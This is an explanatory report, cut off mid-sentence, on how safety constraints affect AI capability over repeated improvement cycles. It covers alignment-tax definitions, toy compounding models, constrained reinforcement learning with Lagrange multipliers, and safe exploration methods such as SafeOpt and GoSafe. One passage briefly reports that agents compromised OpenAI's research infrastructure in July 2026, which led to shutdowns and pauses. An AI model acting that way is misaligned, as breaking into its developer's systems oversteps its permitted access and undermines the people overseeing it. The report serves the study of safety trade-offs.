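# How safety constraints affect AI capability over repeated improvement cycles

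## What can a safety constraint do to a series of improvements?

AI developers improve their systems in rounds. They train a model, test it, change something and train again, and each model they keep becomes the starting point for the next. Each round is an improvement cycle, and a system's capability trajectory is the path of its measured abilities over many cycles. Developers also impose safety constraints, which are requirements that the system, or the process that improves it, must meet even when breaking them would produce a more capable model. For example, a chatbot must refuse to help build a weapon, or a training run must stay inside a sealed computing environment.

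Safety constraints usually hold back capability in some way, and how much this matters in the long run depends on what happens in later cycles. A constraint might delay a gain by a few months, reduce one model's capability by a fixed amount, or shrink every later gain. It might also change the level and kind of capability at which the series settles. Evidence for one of these effects can be very weak evidence for another.

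### One improvement cycle

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* describes a fairly typical cycle for the language model, which the company released in 2026. The cycle began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Anthropic drew that collection from the public web, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, so earlier models influenced this one from the start.

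Fine-tuning came next. It trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning at this stage. The model tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic aimed this training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. It also pays workers to choose between answers, check the answers' safety and attack its models to find faults.

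Anthropic tested the model during training by running several saved snapshots through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare models. For biological risks, it also tested a "helpful-only" version without safeguards and reported the best score that any version reached. The company then judged whether the model crossed the danger thresholds in its risk policy, and released it with protections including automatic filters on dangerous requests.

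The cycle is complete when a released model helps build its successor. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now do a good deal of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort per workday of human labour. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

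People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. So current practice is a partial form of recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps to produce its successor, which then does the same. Even in this partial form, a loss of skill in one model can carry over to the next through the training data the model writes and the quality of the research it does.

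### Where a constraint can act

The most familiar constraints apply to the behaviour of the finished system. Anthropic's filters on biological weapons requests, for example, restrict what reaches the user and leave the developer free to choose how to build the model.

A constraint can also rule out some actions during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from surrounding systems, during research. A learner in a sandbox cannot take certain actions, so it cannot learn from their results.

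Other constraints determine which changes a developer accepts. A safety gate is a test that each proposed change to a system must pass, and a model that fails does not become the starting point for the next cycle, however capable it is. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued for a gate within training itself, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

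Finally, a constraint can take away time or resources. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it confined its Astra model to higher-security environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the total amount of this training barely changed.

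The kinds of constraint overlap. The Astra restrictions, for example, limited what researchers could try and also took up their time. A constraint's long-run effect also depends on more than its kind. Suppose that safety training makes a model slightly worse at mathematics. The weakness may pass to the next model if the developer uses this one to write training material, but it can stay confined to the product that customers see if the developer uses the helpful-only version instead.

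### The alignment tax

Roughly, an AI system is aligned when it tries to do what the people responsible for it want. The EA Forum defines the common term "alignment tax" as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI.

The idea is older than the phrase and began as a claim about time. In *aligning adds time* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes more than four years, the minimum delay is still only two years.

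His evidence was an analogy to rockets, hospital equipment and secure operating systems, which all take far more work than versions that are allowed to fail. He cited NASA software written at 100 times the usual cost per line. None of this evidence measures AI development. Some of the likely drawbacks he listed also need not be delays, such as having to avoid very large neural networks wherever engineers must be able to see how a component works. That rule restricts the design, and more time may not fully make up for it.

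Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano meant a gap in competence, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". When he posted the talk online as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah defined the term in a comment as the extra technical cost of safety. The meaning has stayed broad, and GreaterWrong's *Alignment Tax* page includes developer time, computing power and lost performance. The page also describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of a system's performance, so only unaligned systems are useful.

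Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three disadvantages of aligning a model, which he called taxes, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post circulating by January 2023. A performance tax is a drop in what the aligned model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

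Leike gave rough early estimates of the money and time needed to align a model. He guessed that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop, and most of that expense did not depend on the size of the model. Turning the pretrained GPT-3 into an aligned model took about nine months. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could do the same in three because it could reuse much of the code and data. He did not expect this saving to last, because the methods of the day would stop working once models took on tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

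Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by how much more computing power an aligned model needs per task to match an unaligned model's score on some capability. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. One simple way to use more computing power is best-of-n sampling, where the model produces n answers and a scoring step keeps the best. An aligned model that always needs best-of-2 to catch up does twice the work, so its tax is 100%. Leike also put the tax for needing best-of-4 on a tenth of all tasks at 40%, but this counts all four answers. Counting only the three extra ones, as the 100% figure does, gives 30%.

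This converts benchmark points into money, the figure a company would want when deciding whether to pay. It also assumes that more computing power can recover the lost performance. If the aligned model never reaches Z, however many attempts it makes, no finite T exists.

### Four effects on the same series

Leike's categories describe what a developer gives up in one round. He noted that performance taxes might compound across generations, which would greatly change the result. The example below uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of any real tax. Capability starts at 1 and grows by 10% a cycle, reaching 1.1²⁰, or about 6.73, after 20 cycles.

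| Case | First new model | At the date of the 20th unconstrained cycle | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.10 | 6.73 | Grows 10% a cycle |
| One-off loss: 5%, in the first cycle only | 1.045 | 6.39 | Stays 5% behind |
| Slower growth: 5% loss in every cycle | 1.045 | 2.41 | Falls further behind |
| Delay: every cycle takes 10% longer | 1.10, slightly late | 5.66 | Reaches 6.73 two cycle-lengths later |
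| Different endpoint: a ceiling at 3 | 1.10 | 3.00 | Never passes 3 |

A one-off loss has the mildest effect. A single 5% loss lowers capability after 20 cycles from 6.73 to 6.39, and a little over half a cycle of ordinary growth makes up the difference. If the constraint removes 5% in every cycle, each cycle multiplies capability by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, instead of 1.1. This cuts the growth rate by more than half, so the series needs 44 cycles to pass the level the unconstrained series reached in 20.

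If each cycle takes 10% longer, the developer completes only 20 ÷ 1.1, or about 18.2, cycles in the time the unconstrained series takes to complete 20. This gives a level of 5.66 if growth is smooth. Each cycle still brings its full 10% improvement, and the series can still reach any level. But the lag grows from two cycle-lengths at this point to four by the time the unconstrained series has finished 40 cycles. A single pause would instead delay the series by a fixed amount of time.

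The ceiling has no effect for the first eleven cycles, which bring capability to 2.85. The next cycle would raise it to 3.14, but the ceiling stops it at 3, and extra time does not raise it further. A real system could also end up with a different mix of skills, stronger in some and weaker in others, which a single number for capability would not show.

### Why one before-and-after test is not enough

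Suppose a researcher tests the first new model in each of these series. The models with the one-off loss and the slower growth both score 5% below the unconstrained model, while those with the delay and the ceiling match it. By the twentieth cycle, however, the series with the one-off loss has reached 6.39 and the series with slower growth only 2.41, and the series with the ceiling has permanently stopped improving.

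Comparing a model before and after its own safety training understates the constraint's total effect, even for a later model. In the slower-growth series, the twentieth model scores 2.54 before safety training and 2.41 after it, again a loss of 5%. By then the unconstrained series has reached 6.73, so the total shortfall is 64%. The comparison misses most of it because the "before" model already carries the losses from nineteen earlier cycles. The proper baseline is a series with no constraint in any cycle, but no developer builds a second twenty-generation series of a leading model.

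A constraint that only causes delay has no visible effect on a graph of capability against the number of cycles. Plotting capability against the date shows the delay, but longer cycles then look the same as smaller gains per cycle. To tell these apart, a researcher has to record both the date and the cycle number over several cycles.

Most published measurements compare capability once, before and after a constraint is added, and even these results vary. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) tested models with and without a prompt that steered them towards being helpful, honest and harmless. In tests of models with extra training on code, the prompt made the smaller ones significantly worse, but noticeably improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On Lambada, a test of predicting words in a text,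 the prompt caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size. A steady 5% loss per cycle is therefore a simplification, since the effect on capability can change in both size and direction as models grow.

Language also makes a difference. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares how often aligned and unaligned versions of the same models refuse requests. On the XSTest benchmark in Thai, the aligned version of Google's Gemma-3-27B refused 21% of the time, while the unaligned version never refused. The aligned version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B refused slightly less often than the unaligned one.

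Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the top score. If one model scores 90%, a model several times more capable can score at most 100%, and a large gap between two series can disappear from the results once both reach the top. The evaluation group METR has encountered a similar problem with the abilities that matter most for the next cycle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills models need for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

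## When does a safety limit lower the best achievable result?

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning train systems to earn a high score while keeping harm within a limit. They have a mathematical model of when such a limit lowers the best achievable score. The model covers training within a single improvement cycle, and most of the supporting experiments use simulated robots.

### The constrained Markov decision process

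Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight.

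A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number, a cost, for unsafe events such as touching a hazard. It also sets a limit d on the expected total cost. Writing R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π and C(π) for its expected cost, the problem is:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Suppose a delivery robot has two actions. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 at a safety cost of 1, and driving slowly earns 6 at no cost. If the robot drives fast with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is p. When the limit on expected cost is d = 0.25, the robot can drive fast at most a quarter of the time, so its highest expected reward is 7, compared with 10 without the limit.

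This constraint is binding, because relaxing it would raise the best achievable result. Longer training cannot raise the result above 7, because no mixture of the two actions within the limit earns more. If d is 1 or more, the robot can drive fast all the time and earn 10. The constraint is then slack, and training ends at the same point as it would without the constraint.

The limit applies to an average, so the best policy at d = 0.25 still takes the risky action one time in four. That may be acceptable for tyre wear but not for collisions with people. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a developer who cannot tolerate any violation should set d to zero, which lowers the best reward in the example to 6.

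### What the multiplier measures

The standard way to solve such a problem is to put the reward and the constraint into one formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here the multiplier λ sets how much L falls for each unit of cost above the limit. The method works because the policy is chosen as if against an opponent who sees it and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the safe policy with the highest reward.

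The result is the same if the opponent sets the penalty first. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 proof of this property, known as strong duality. The paper also assumes that at least one policy satisfies the constraint by some margin.

For the robot with d = 0.25, the Lagrangian is 6 + 0.25λ + (4 − λ)p. When λ is below 4, the robot does best by always driving fast (p = 1), which gives L = 10 − 0.75λ. When λ is above 4, it does best by always driving slowly (p = 0), which gives L = 6 + 0.25λ. This best value of L falls until λ reaches 4 and rises after that, so its minimum is 7, at λ = 4.

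So the multiplier is 4, which is the reward gained per unit increase in the limit. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.35 would raise the best reward from 7 to 7.4. For a slack constraint the multiplier is zero, because raising the limit does not increase the best reward.

### How training finds the multiplier

A developer rarely knows the right multiplier in advance. Primal-dual methods learn it alongside the policy, by repeating three steps:

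1. Run the current policy and estimate its reward and cost.
2. Change the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost was above the limit, and lower it if the cost was below.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the last step as λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η sets the size of each adjustment. Safe RLHF applies the same idea to chatbots, using separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

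Near the limit, these methods tend to alternate between exceeding it and staying under it. Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 0.6, and always picks the better action at the current λ. Each fast round exceeds the limit by 0.75, so λ rises by 0.45. Each slow round is 0.25 under it, so λ falls by 0.15. The robot drives fast for nine rounds, until λ reaches 4.05, and then slows down. One slow round lowers λ to 3.90, which is low enough for the robot to drive fast again. That fast round raises λ to 4.35, and three slow rounds bring it back to 3.90. This four-round cycle then repeats forever.

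Constraint violations can swing up and down during training because the penalty weight λ reflects past violations. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the ordinary update of λ to integral control, in which a controller responds to accumulated error. Adding terms that respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing reduced the swings.

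Calculating the best multiplier λ exactly in each round does not help by itself. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed policy, the exact answer is zero when the safety cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when it is above. Their method adds a curved penalty on λ and gives more weight to high-scoring attempts, so λ changes smoothly and can start to rise before the policy breaks the limit.

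When the limit is zero, λ can rise but never fall, because the cost can never be below zero. Wagner and colleagues note that the result then depends heavily on λ's starting value, with small values permitting unsafe behaviour and large ones making the policy permanently too cautious.

### Safe on average

The robot drives fast once every four rounds. Its average cost is exactly 0.25 and its average reward is exactly 7, so the average policy is the best safe policy, but none of the individual policies is. Three are too cautious and earn 6, and the fourth has four times the permitted cost.

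Many mathematical guarantees for primal-dual methods apply only to the average violation across all rounds, so a cautious round can cancel an unsafe one. The robot's violations sum to 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 in each block. Müller and colleagues use a stricter measure that counts only the rounds over the limit. Under this measure, the robot's total grows by 0.75 in every block, without end.

They also gave the first primal-dual algorithm whose average violation per round, by the stricter measure, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. It damps the swings by adding a small bonus for varied actions and a small penalty on large multipliers. The proof applies to problems small enough to list every state and action. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that a learner that starts with a strictly safe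 policy can, with high probability, avoid every violation while it learns.

The difference matters for repeated improvement because a developer normally carries one model into the next cycle, not a random draw from everything the training run produced. If training stopped after a fast round, the developer would carry the unsafe robot forward. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) therefore aims for a guarantee about the final policy.

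### Losses from the constraint and losses from the algorithm

Suppose a training method leaves the robot driving slowly all the time, with d = 0.25. The robot earns 6, which is 4 less than it would earn without a limit. The limit accounts for 3 of those points, because the best safe policy earns 7. The remaining point is lost because the training method didn't find that policy, and a better method could recover it.

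In realistic tasks nobody knows the best safe reward, but comparing several algorithms under the same limit gives some idea of it. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) tested a new primal-dual method against 11 others on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. CSPO adds an extra correction whenever the policy breaks the limit. This correction is stronger where the cost is less sensitive to changes in the policy. It is zero when the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which safe policy is best.

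The table gives results for four of the tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The first three reward a robot for moving forward and record a cost when it moves too fast. In the fourth, Point Goal, a robot must reach a target while avoiding hazards. PPO-Lagrangian is a standard primal-dual method. C-TRPO is designed to keep every update within the set of safe policies.

| Task | CSPO: reward (cost) | PPO-Lagrangian: reward (cost) | C-TRPO: reward (cost) |
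|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,043 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,749 (15.3) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,597 (23.2) |
| Point Goal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 19.3 (24.8) |

Every average cost in the table is within the limit, so the constraint cannot explain the differences in reward. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian earned little more than a third of what CSPO did, although PPO-Lagrangian's results varied a lot between runs. CSPO outperformed all the other methods on the navigation tasks, but on HalfCheetah, C-TRPO earned 37% more than CSPO at almost the same cost. At least that much of CSPO's shortfall on HalfCheetah therefore came from the algorithm.

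Wagner and colleagues found a larger gap with a limit of zero. They compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. Their "safe reward" is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. They then raised the limit to 15 for some of the older methods. These are the results on Car Circle, where a simulated car earns reward for circling quickly within a boundary:

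| Method | Limit 0: safe reward | Limit 0: episodes without violation | Limit 15: safe reward | Limit 15: episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | not applicable | not applicable |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | 8.3 | 54% |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 | 97% | 11 | 69% |
| RCPO | 10 | 90% | 9.4 | 61% |

CPO, an older method that tries to keep every update within the limit, earned a safe reward of 0.96 under the zero limit and 8.3 when the limit was relaxed. Most of that difference came from CPO itself, since SB-TRPO earned 7.5 with the same share of violation-free episodes as CPO at zero. Testing only CPO would therefore exaggerate how much the zero limit lowers the achievable reward. The best safe reward may be even higher than 7.5, since RCPO, a primal-dual method, earned 10 with 90% of its episodes free of violations.

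The comparison is less clear on harder tasks, because no method came close to the zero limit. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.6 with 68% of episodes free of violations, while CPO had −1.3 with 86%. SB-TRPO earned more reward but was less safe, so the gap between them mixes the two kinds of loss.

### When more training helps

More training does not always recover the reward an algorithm loses to a safety limit, as a small example from Wagner and colleagues shows. A learner can enter a second state, where one action is safe and rewarding and the other may incur a cost. The best policy always enters and then takes the safe action. When CPO cannot find a nearby policy within the limit, it ignores reward and cuts cost as fast as it can. As long as the learner might choose the dangerous action, entering the second state carries some risk, so CPO never makes entering more likely.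 If the learner initially enters 30% of the time, it can never earn more than 30% of the best safe reward.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the greatest possible reduction in safety cost (75% in the main experiments). The learner can use the rest of the update to gain reward, or to make the second state safer before visiting it more often. In finite problems, an idealised version of the method converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. The practical version uses approximations and has no such guarantee.

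Its training curves do fit the theory. On the Point Button task, both reward and safety were still improving in a run 125% longer than the original, while the older methods had levelled off. A researcher who saw only those methods could easily have mistaken their plateau for the best result the constraint allows.

An algorithm can also end up below the best achievable reward because it is maximising the wrong objective. Penalty methods replace the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty for breaking the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) introduced one called IP3O, which also rewards the learner for staying well inside the limit. With a limit of 25, IP3O had the fewest violations overall in two of the paper's three groups of single-robot tasks. In one of those two, a set of driving and gathering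 tasks called Bullet Safety Gymnasium, it also gave up a little reward.

In the delivery robot example, with a penalty factor of 5 and the setting that IP3O used on its running tasks, the robot would do best by driving fast about 14% of the time, and would earn 6.55 instead of 7. Longer training would only bring it closer to 6.55. According to one theorem in the paper, the method keeps the original solution whenever the penalty factor is at least as large as the multiplier, which is 4 here. The example contradicts this, and the paper acknowledges in its appendix that the extra incentive limits the best reward.

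### What the model leaves out

The constrained Markov decision process assumes that the cost signal is correct. Suppose the robot's sensors miss half the harm from driving fast and record a cost of 0.5 instead of 1. The robot will then drive fast half the time and earn a reward of 8. It will appear to stay within the limit, but its true cost will be twice what the developer allowed. If the sensors record a cost of 2 instead, the robot will drive fast only an eighth of the time and earn 6.5. Even a correct signal can carry too little information. In the navigation tasks, the robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it learns little from a near miss.

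The model also fixes the set of possible policies. In the CSPO experiments, every policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and training could change its weights but not its design. An improvement cycle can also change the design or add tools and sensors, which can change the best safe result even if the limit stays the same.

Suppose the next version of the delivery robot has better brakes, which give it a third action that earns 9 at a cost of 0.2. With d = 0.25, the best safe reward rises from 7 to about 9.06, and the loss from the constraint falls from 3 to less than 1. If the robot instead gets a more powerful motor, which adds an action that earns 20 at a cost of 2, the best safe reward rises only to 7.75, while the best reward without a limit doubles to 20. A limit of 1, which did not reduce the old robot's best reward, now reduces the new one's from 20 to 13.

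## Does staying safe while learning change where learning ends?

While it was learning, the delivery robot broke its limit in one round out of four. That does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot could hit someone. A learner that has to stay safe at every step cannot try each option to see what happens, so it may never discover a safe option better than the one it ends up with.

### Expanding a known safe set

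Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for learning under this stricter rule, in 2015. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended it to several safety constraints at once and used it to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft.

The learner searches for the setting a with the best performance. Each setting has a safety margin g(a), such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a test run, and counts as safe if that margin is at least zero. Performance and margin are unknown in advance, and each test gives a noisy measurement of both. The learner starts from at least one setting that the developer already knows is safe. It also needs a number L, the most the margin can change per unit of distance between two settings.

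After each test, a statistical model called a Gaussian process gives a range that very probably contains the true margin. The bottom of this range, l(a), is the learner's cautious estimate. SafeOpt adds a new setting a′ to the safe set if some setting a already in the set satisfies:

l(a) − L × |a − a′| ≥ 0

Even if the margin fell as fast as it could from a to a′, it would not be negative at a′. With several constraints, a′ has to pass this check for each one.

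Suppose the delivery robot's only setting is its speed, and its distance from obstacles can change by at most 0.5 metres for each 1 km/h change in speed. The developer knows that 4 km/h is safe, and a test at that speed gives a cautious margin of 2 metres. That margin covers a change of 4 km/h, so every speed up to 8 km/h joins the safe set. A test at 8 km/h gives a margin of 1 metre, which extends the set to 10 km/h. If the margin at 10 km/h is 0.6 metres, the set extends to 11.2 km/h. The steps get shorter as the robot approaches the limit of what is safe.

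In each round, SafeOpt tests the setting with the most uncertain outcome among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set, so not every test is aimed at expansion.

### What the guarantee covers

The reachable safe set contains every setting that a learner could learn is safe by repeatedly applying this rule from its starting set. Berkenkamp and colleagues define it exactly by assuming that the learner can measure margins to within a small error ε. They start with the starting set, add each setting a′ for which g(a) − ε − L × |a − a′| ≥ 0 for some a already in the set, and repeat until no more settings qualify.

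Their theorem guarantees, with a probability the developer chooses, such as 99%, both that every setting SafeOpt tests is safe and that, after a finite number of tests, the setting it recommends performs within ε of the best in the reachable safe set. The best safe setting overall may lie outside that set, and Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that no learner could find it from the same starting knowledge without risking a violation.

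If the best option is inside the reachable safe set, caution only delays finding it. If a better option lies outside, caution changes where learning ends, because further tests do not enlarge the set once the safety rule allows no more additions.

The reachable set can also be smaller than it first appears. If the robot's speed changes in steps of 1 km/h and ε is 0.1 metres, moving up one step takes a margin of at least 0.1 + 0.5, or 0.6 metres. A robot that reaches a safe speed with a margin of 0.5 metres can't go any faster, even if the margin widens again at higher speeds. Doubling L to 1 as a precaution raises the required margin to 1.1 metres and may put more speeds out of reach. Setting L too low is worse, because the rule can then approve unsafe speeds.

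Later versions of the algorithm have kept this limit. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) extends the method to cases where measurements are sometimes wildly wrong or some settings give noisier results than others, but the method still guarantees only the best option in the reachable safe set.

### A better option across an unsafe gap

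In a gas turbine, sound waves and the flame can reinforce each other until the pressure swings damage the engine. Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024), in *BOATS*, used SafeOpt to tune controllers that damp these swings, and tested the method on laboratory combustors. They also made up a problem to show where the method can fail. It has a single setting between 0 and 16, and a lower score is better.

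The safe settings form two separate regions, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The learner starts near 2, where the published formula gives a score of about 322 (lower is better). A learner that only moved to lower scores would stay there, because the score rises to about 820 before it falls again. SafeOpt gets past this peak and finds the low point near 7.5, with a score of about 101. The best setting is 14, in the second region, with a score of about −155, but SafeOpt never reaches it.

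The expansion rule cannot cross the gap. To approve 14 from 9, the learner would need a margin at 9 large enough to cover a distance of 5. That margin would also cover the distance of 2 to setting 11, so 11 would have to be safe, and it isn't. The version Dharmaputra and colleagues used replaces L with the Gaussian process's uncertainty, and it did not cross the gap either.

The learner ends up at 101 instead of −155 only because it had to stay safe while learning. The usual measure of a constraint's effect on performance, its multiplier, would not include any of this loss. Setting 14 is the best option with or without the constraint and lies well inside the limit, so the constraint is not binding there and its multiplier is zero.

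Dharmaputra and colleagues note that SafeOpt could have found 14 if its initial safe settings had included some nearby. Temporarily raising the limit could also have worked. According to the formula, the constrained quantity peaks at about 5.3 in the gap, while the limit is about 4. Raising the limit to 6 would join the two regions, and once the learner had found 14, the developer could restore the old limit without losing anything. This only helps if the developer can accept the extra risk while the limit is higher.

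The problem is artificial, so we can't infer from it how often real machines have separate safe regions. But Dharmaputra and colleagues expect that the same thing could happen in an experiment.

### Crossing the gap with a backup

SafeOpt treats each test as something that, once started, has to run to the end. A robot's test takes time, however, and someone watching can often step in before anything breaks. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, used this to search for safe regions that SafeOpt cannot reach. Their method has three stages:

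1. Run SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting position.
2. Explore safe combinations of controller settings and starting positions, to learn which settings can take over safely from which positions.
3. Try settings from anywhere in the range, and switch to a backup controller if the robot gets close to a position from which no known backup could save it.

If a test in the third stage finishes without an intervention, its setting joins the safe set. The learner then repeats the first two stages in the new region.

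The team tried GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm has to keep a pole upright, and let it adjust two controller settings. After 20 tests, ordinary SafeOpt had found the best controller it could in the first region. GoSafe spent another 100 tests learning when its backups worked, and then searched more widely. It had to stop most of those tests early, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell during the experiment.

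Baumann and colleagues also tested an algorithm that avoids likely failures but does not rule them out. It found a similarly good controller after 28 tests with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 tests with 7 failures in another. On this pendulum, learning could avoid every failure and still end with a similarly good controller, but it took more than 100 extra tests. SafeOpt avoided failures with far fewer tests but ended with the slightly worse controller.

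GoSafe has more requirements than SafeOpt. It must observe the robot's position and speed often enough to react in time. The same settings and starting position must always produce the same motion, and the safety margin must change at a limited rate as the starting position changes.

Even then, GoSafe may miss the best safe controller. Its guarantee applies only if that controller always keeps the robot within the area where the learner can find a working backup. Suppose the best controller swings the arm out wide before it settles, and no known backup works from there. GoSafe will interrupt that controller every time, even though it would have been safe if left alone. The method also cannot prevent harm that happens too suddenly for a backup to stop or that the sensors do not detect.

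### When a constraint speeds up learning

A safety constraint can also help a learner by forcing it to do something informative. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved this for a controller that keeps a single quantity, such as a room's temperature, near a target. If x is the current distance from the target and u is the control, the next distance is:

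x′ = a·x + b·u + noise

The learner is not given a or b. It is penalized for being far from the target and for using strong controls, and it has to keep the expected next distance, a·x + b·u, between two bounds.

Without the bounds, the best controller responds in proportion to the distance, with u = −Kx. The expected next distance is (a − bK)·x, so the learner can work out a − bK from the data, but not a and b separately. Suppose the true values are a = 1 and b = 0.5, and the controller uses K = 1. The distance halves at each step on average. It would also halve if a were 1.5 and b were 1, so the learner cannot tell the two cases apart however long it runs. To tell them apart, it has to vary its controls on purpose, which makes its performance worse.

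Now suppose the expected next distance must not exceed 1. At a distance of 4, the usual control of −4 would give an expected distance of 2, so the controller has to apply a stronger control. A control of −6 brings the expected distance to exactly 1. If a were 1.5 and b were 1, the same control would bring it to 0. The two cases now give different results, so the learner can tell which is true just by obeying the constraint.

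When the noise regularly pushes the system against its bounds, the error in the estimates of a and b shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. When the bounds rarely matter, the algorithm can tolerate an error of about 1/T^(1/4) over a run of T steps. Ignoring constant factors, these errors are 0.01 and 0.1 for 10,000 steps.

This faster learning does not lead to a better bound on the total loss. Without an active constraint, the error in a and b is about 1/T^(1/4), and each step adds a loss roughly proportional to the square of that error. The total over T steps is then about T × (1/T^(1/4))² = √T. With an active constraint, the error falls to about 1/√T, but Schiffer and Janson can only show that the loss per step is at most proportional to the error itself, so the bound is again T × 1/√T = √T. This still improves on earlier guarantees for the constrained problem,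 which allowed the loss to grow as T^(2/3) and made safety seem to slow learning.

In this setting, staying safe while learning does not change where learning ends. The average loss per step falls towards zero, so the learner approaches the performance of the best controller of its type, which is a proportional controller with corrections at the bounds.

The setting is very narrow, though. The system is linear, with one state variable and one control variable. The developer knows the noise distribution, roughly where a and b lie, and an initial controller that is safe with some room to experiment. The safe states also form a single range around the target, so no unsafe states lie between them. Schiffer and Janson chose one dimension because the problem has no simple exact solution even when the learner knows a and b.

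### When to introduce the constraint

A developer who can tolerate violations during training, for example in a simulator, does not have to apply the constraint from the start. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training simulated robots on the hardest versions of four tasks. Each method had 500 million training steps in total, and the finished robot had to keep its average cost per episode below 25.

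Direct training used the hardest version and the constraint from the start. The curriculum split the steps equally between an easy, a medium and a hard version, and applied the constraint throughout. For transfer, the researchers trained a robot on the hardest version without the constraint for the first half of the steps, then used the second half to make it safe.

Direct training produced some very cautious robots. In Walker Pathway, a two-legged robot has to walk forward without stepping into hazard zones. Four standard safe methods finished the hardest version with average costs between 6.3 and 14.8, far below the limit of 25, and the highest reward among them was 2,098. PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward, earned 4,303 at a cost of 8.9. The limit therefore allowed at least twice the reward that any of the four earned.

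Transfer helped on this task, and the robots used more of the cost they were allowed. The results on the other three tasks were mixed:

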